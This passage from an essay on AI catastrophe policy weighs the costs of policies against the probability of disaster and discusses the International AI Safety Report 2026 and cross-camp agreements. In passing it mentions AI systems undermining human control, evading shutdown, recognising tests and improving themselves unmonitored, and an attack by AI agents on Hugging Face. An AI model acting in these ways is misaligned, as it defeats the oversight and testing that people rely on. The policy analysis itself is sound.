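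Whether the response should be the same depends on what it costs and how much it helps. Suppose a policy costs C and prevents a fraction r of catastrophes that would each cause a loss L. If p is the probability of catastrophe without the policy, the policy is worth its cost when

p × r × L > C

The break-even probability is therefore C / (r × L). If it is below 1%, people who put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and people who put it at 25% should both support the policy. If it is above 25%, both should oppose it. They have to settle their disagreement only if the break-even probability lies between their estimates.

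The table applies this to three invented policies. It assumes that the catastrophe would kill 5 billion people, about 60% of humanity, and that society would pay $1 million to save a life. The loss would then be $5,000 trillion.

| Policy | Cost | Share of catastrophes prevented | Break-even probability | Worth it at 1%? | Worth it at 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests of new models | $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |
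| One-year delay in development | $1 trillion | 1% | 2% | No | Yes |
| Long halt that many developers evade | $100 trillion | 5% | 40% | No | No |

The skeptic's remark is right about policies like the first one, but whether to support the delay depends on the exact number. Even when both people support a policy, they may disagree about how far to take it, because the person at 25% should be willing to pay up to 25 times as much for the same reduction in risk. The table also leaves out the most confident skeptics. Someone who put the chance of mass death at one in a million would oppose even the tests, unless the tests had other benefits.

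Narayanan and Kapoor see the same arithmetic as a reason for caution. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could justify stopping AI development, but they think such a drastic step would be very unwise on such weak evidence. They are also wary of people who count every life that might exist in the future. Counting those lives makes the loss almost unlimited, so the break-even probability falls close to zero and nearly any policy that might help seems worthwhile. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

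The effect of a policy, r, may be as hard to estimate as the risk. If halting development would increase the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, r is negative. A halt would then be unjustified at any probability of catastrophe, and the higher the probability, the worse a halt would be. Another reader of their essay pointed out that it isn't clear what an AI policy should be compared with. For climate change, we can imagine business as usual with no effort to cut emissions. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions.

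### Preparing for smaller disasters

A government can do a lot without knowing the probability of extinction. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, experts put the probability of an AI disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%, and superforecasters put it at 70%. Either figure would justify planning for such a disaster.

Cybercrime is an even easier case, because better defenses against fraud and hacking would probably be worth paying for under any forecast of AI progress in the survey. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expects more than twice as much by 2031 even if AI progress is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor also approve of forecasting AI's economic effects and other milestones, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on them.

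The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* extends this approach to catastrophes. It makes resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the main response to catastrophic risk, and treats reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. A later essay from the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, responds to the argument that AI could quickly become dangerous in so many fields that governments should restrict what companies release. It recommends improving the normal policymaking process instead, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

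Stronger power grids, backup systems and better disease surveillance would reduce the damage from many kinds of disaster, including some that would kill a tenth of humanity. But recovery requires survivors who are still in control. People who expect AI to overpower every defense will therefore see these measures as useful but too weak to replace other policies.

### A report without a probability

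The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows how a group can describe the risk of losing control of AI without agreeing on how large it is. Yoshua Bengio led the work, and more than 100 experts contributed. Kapoor was one of the writers. Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton were both senior advisers, though Hinton is far more worried about AI than Narayanan or Kapoor.

The report gives no probability for loss of control. It states that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe. It attributes the disagreement to three questions:

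- Will AI systems become able to undermine human control?
- Will they tend to use that ability?
- Will people deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do so?

Researchers can collect evidence on each of these questions, and governments can influence the last one directly by limiting what AI systems may do in power grids or banks. Sources on future capabilities include forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which range from stagnation to accelerating progress.

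The International AI Safety Report says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that do not work or even do harm, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report explains both dangers but makes no policy recommendations. That probably helped so many contributors accept it, but it leaves out how much a government should be willing to pay to reduce the risks. The report also acknowledges that nobody knows how to set the thresholds of danger above which safeguards should be mandatory.

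Some of the report's judgments may age quickly. It covers evidence published before December 2025 and concludes that AI systems at that time posed no immediate risk of loss of control, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Agreement without a shared probability

Governments can agree on a policy for different reasons, because each only has to prefer the agreement to no agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear arsenals while scientists were still arguing about nuclear winter.

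People with sharply opposed views of AI have already agreed on some policies. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave two of the highest estimates among Carlsmith's reviewers, helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. In November 2025 they joined Narayanan and Kapoor in publishing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. The two sides agreed that AI should not control critical systems on its own, that developers should be more open and accept independent audits, and that governments need the capacity to track AI progress. They also opposed letting AI systems improve themselves without monitoring. These measures are much less burdensome than a long halt in development, so people with very different estimates could all think them worthwhile.

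Expensive measures are easier to agree on if they take effect only after a warning sign. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw mentions such "if-then" commitments as a practical approach. Suppose two governments consider a treaty that would pause AI development, at a cost of $1 trillion, if testers found that AI could replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown. In the 2023 study, the median skeptic gave that finding a 1% chance by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. A government that shared the skeptic's estimate would expect the treaty to cost $10 billion on average, and one that shared the concerned participant's would expect $250 billion. The skeptical government might sign because it doubts that the pause will ever happen, and the concerned one because it wants a pause if the danger appears.

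Both governments would still have to agree on the test and trust its results, and trusting them is getting harder as models learn to recognize tests. Each government would also need a way to check that the other had paused. The report lists China but not the United States among the countries that nominated advisers, so even a shared assessment of the evidence may lack one of the governments that such a treaty would need most. A government that signed because it thought the warning sign improbable might try to withdraw when the sign appeared, so the treaty would have to delay or penalize withdrawal.
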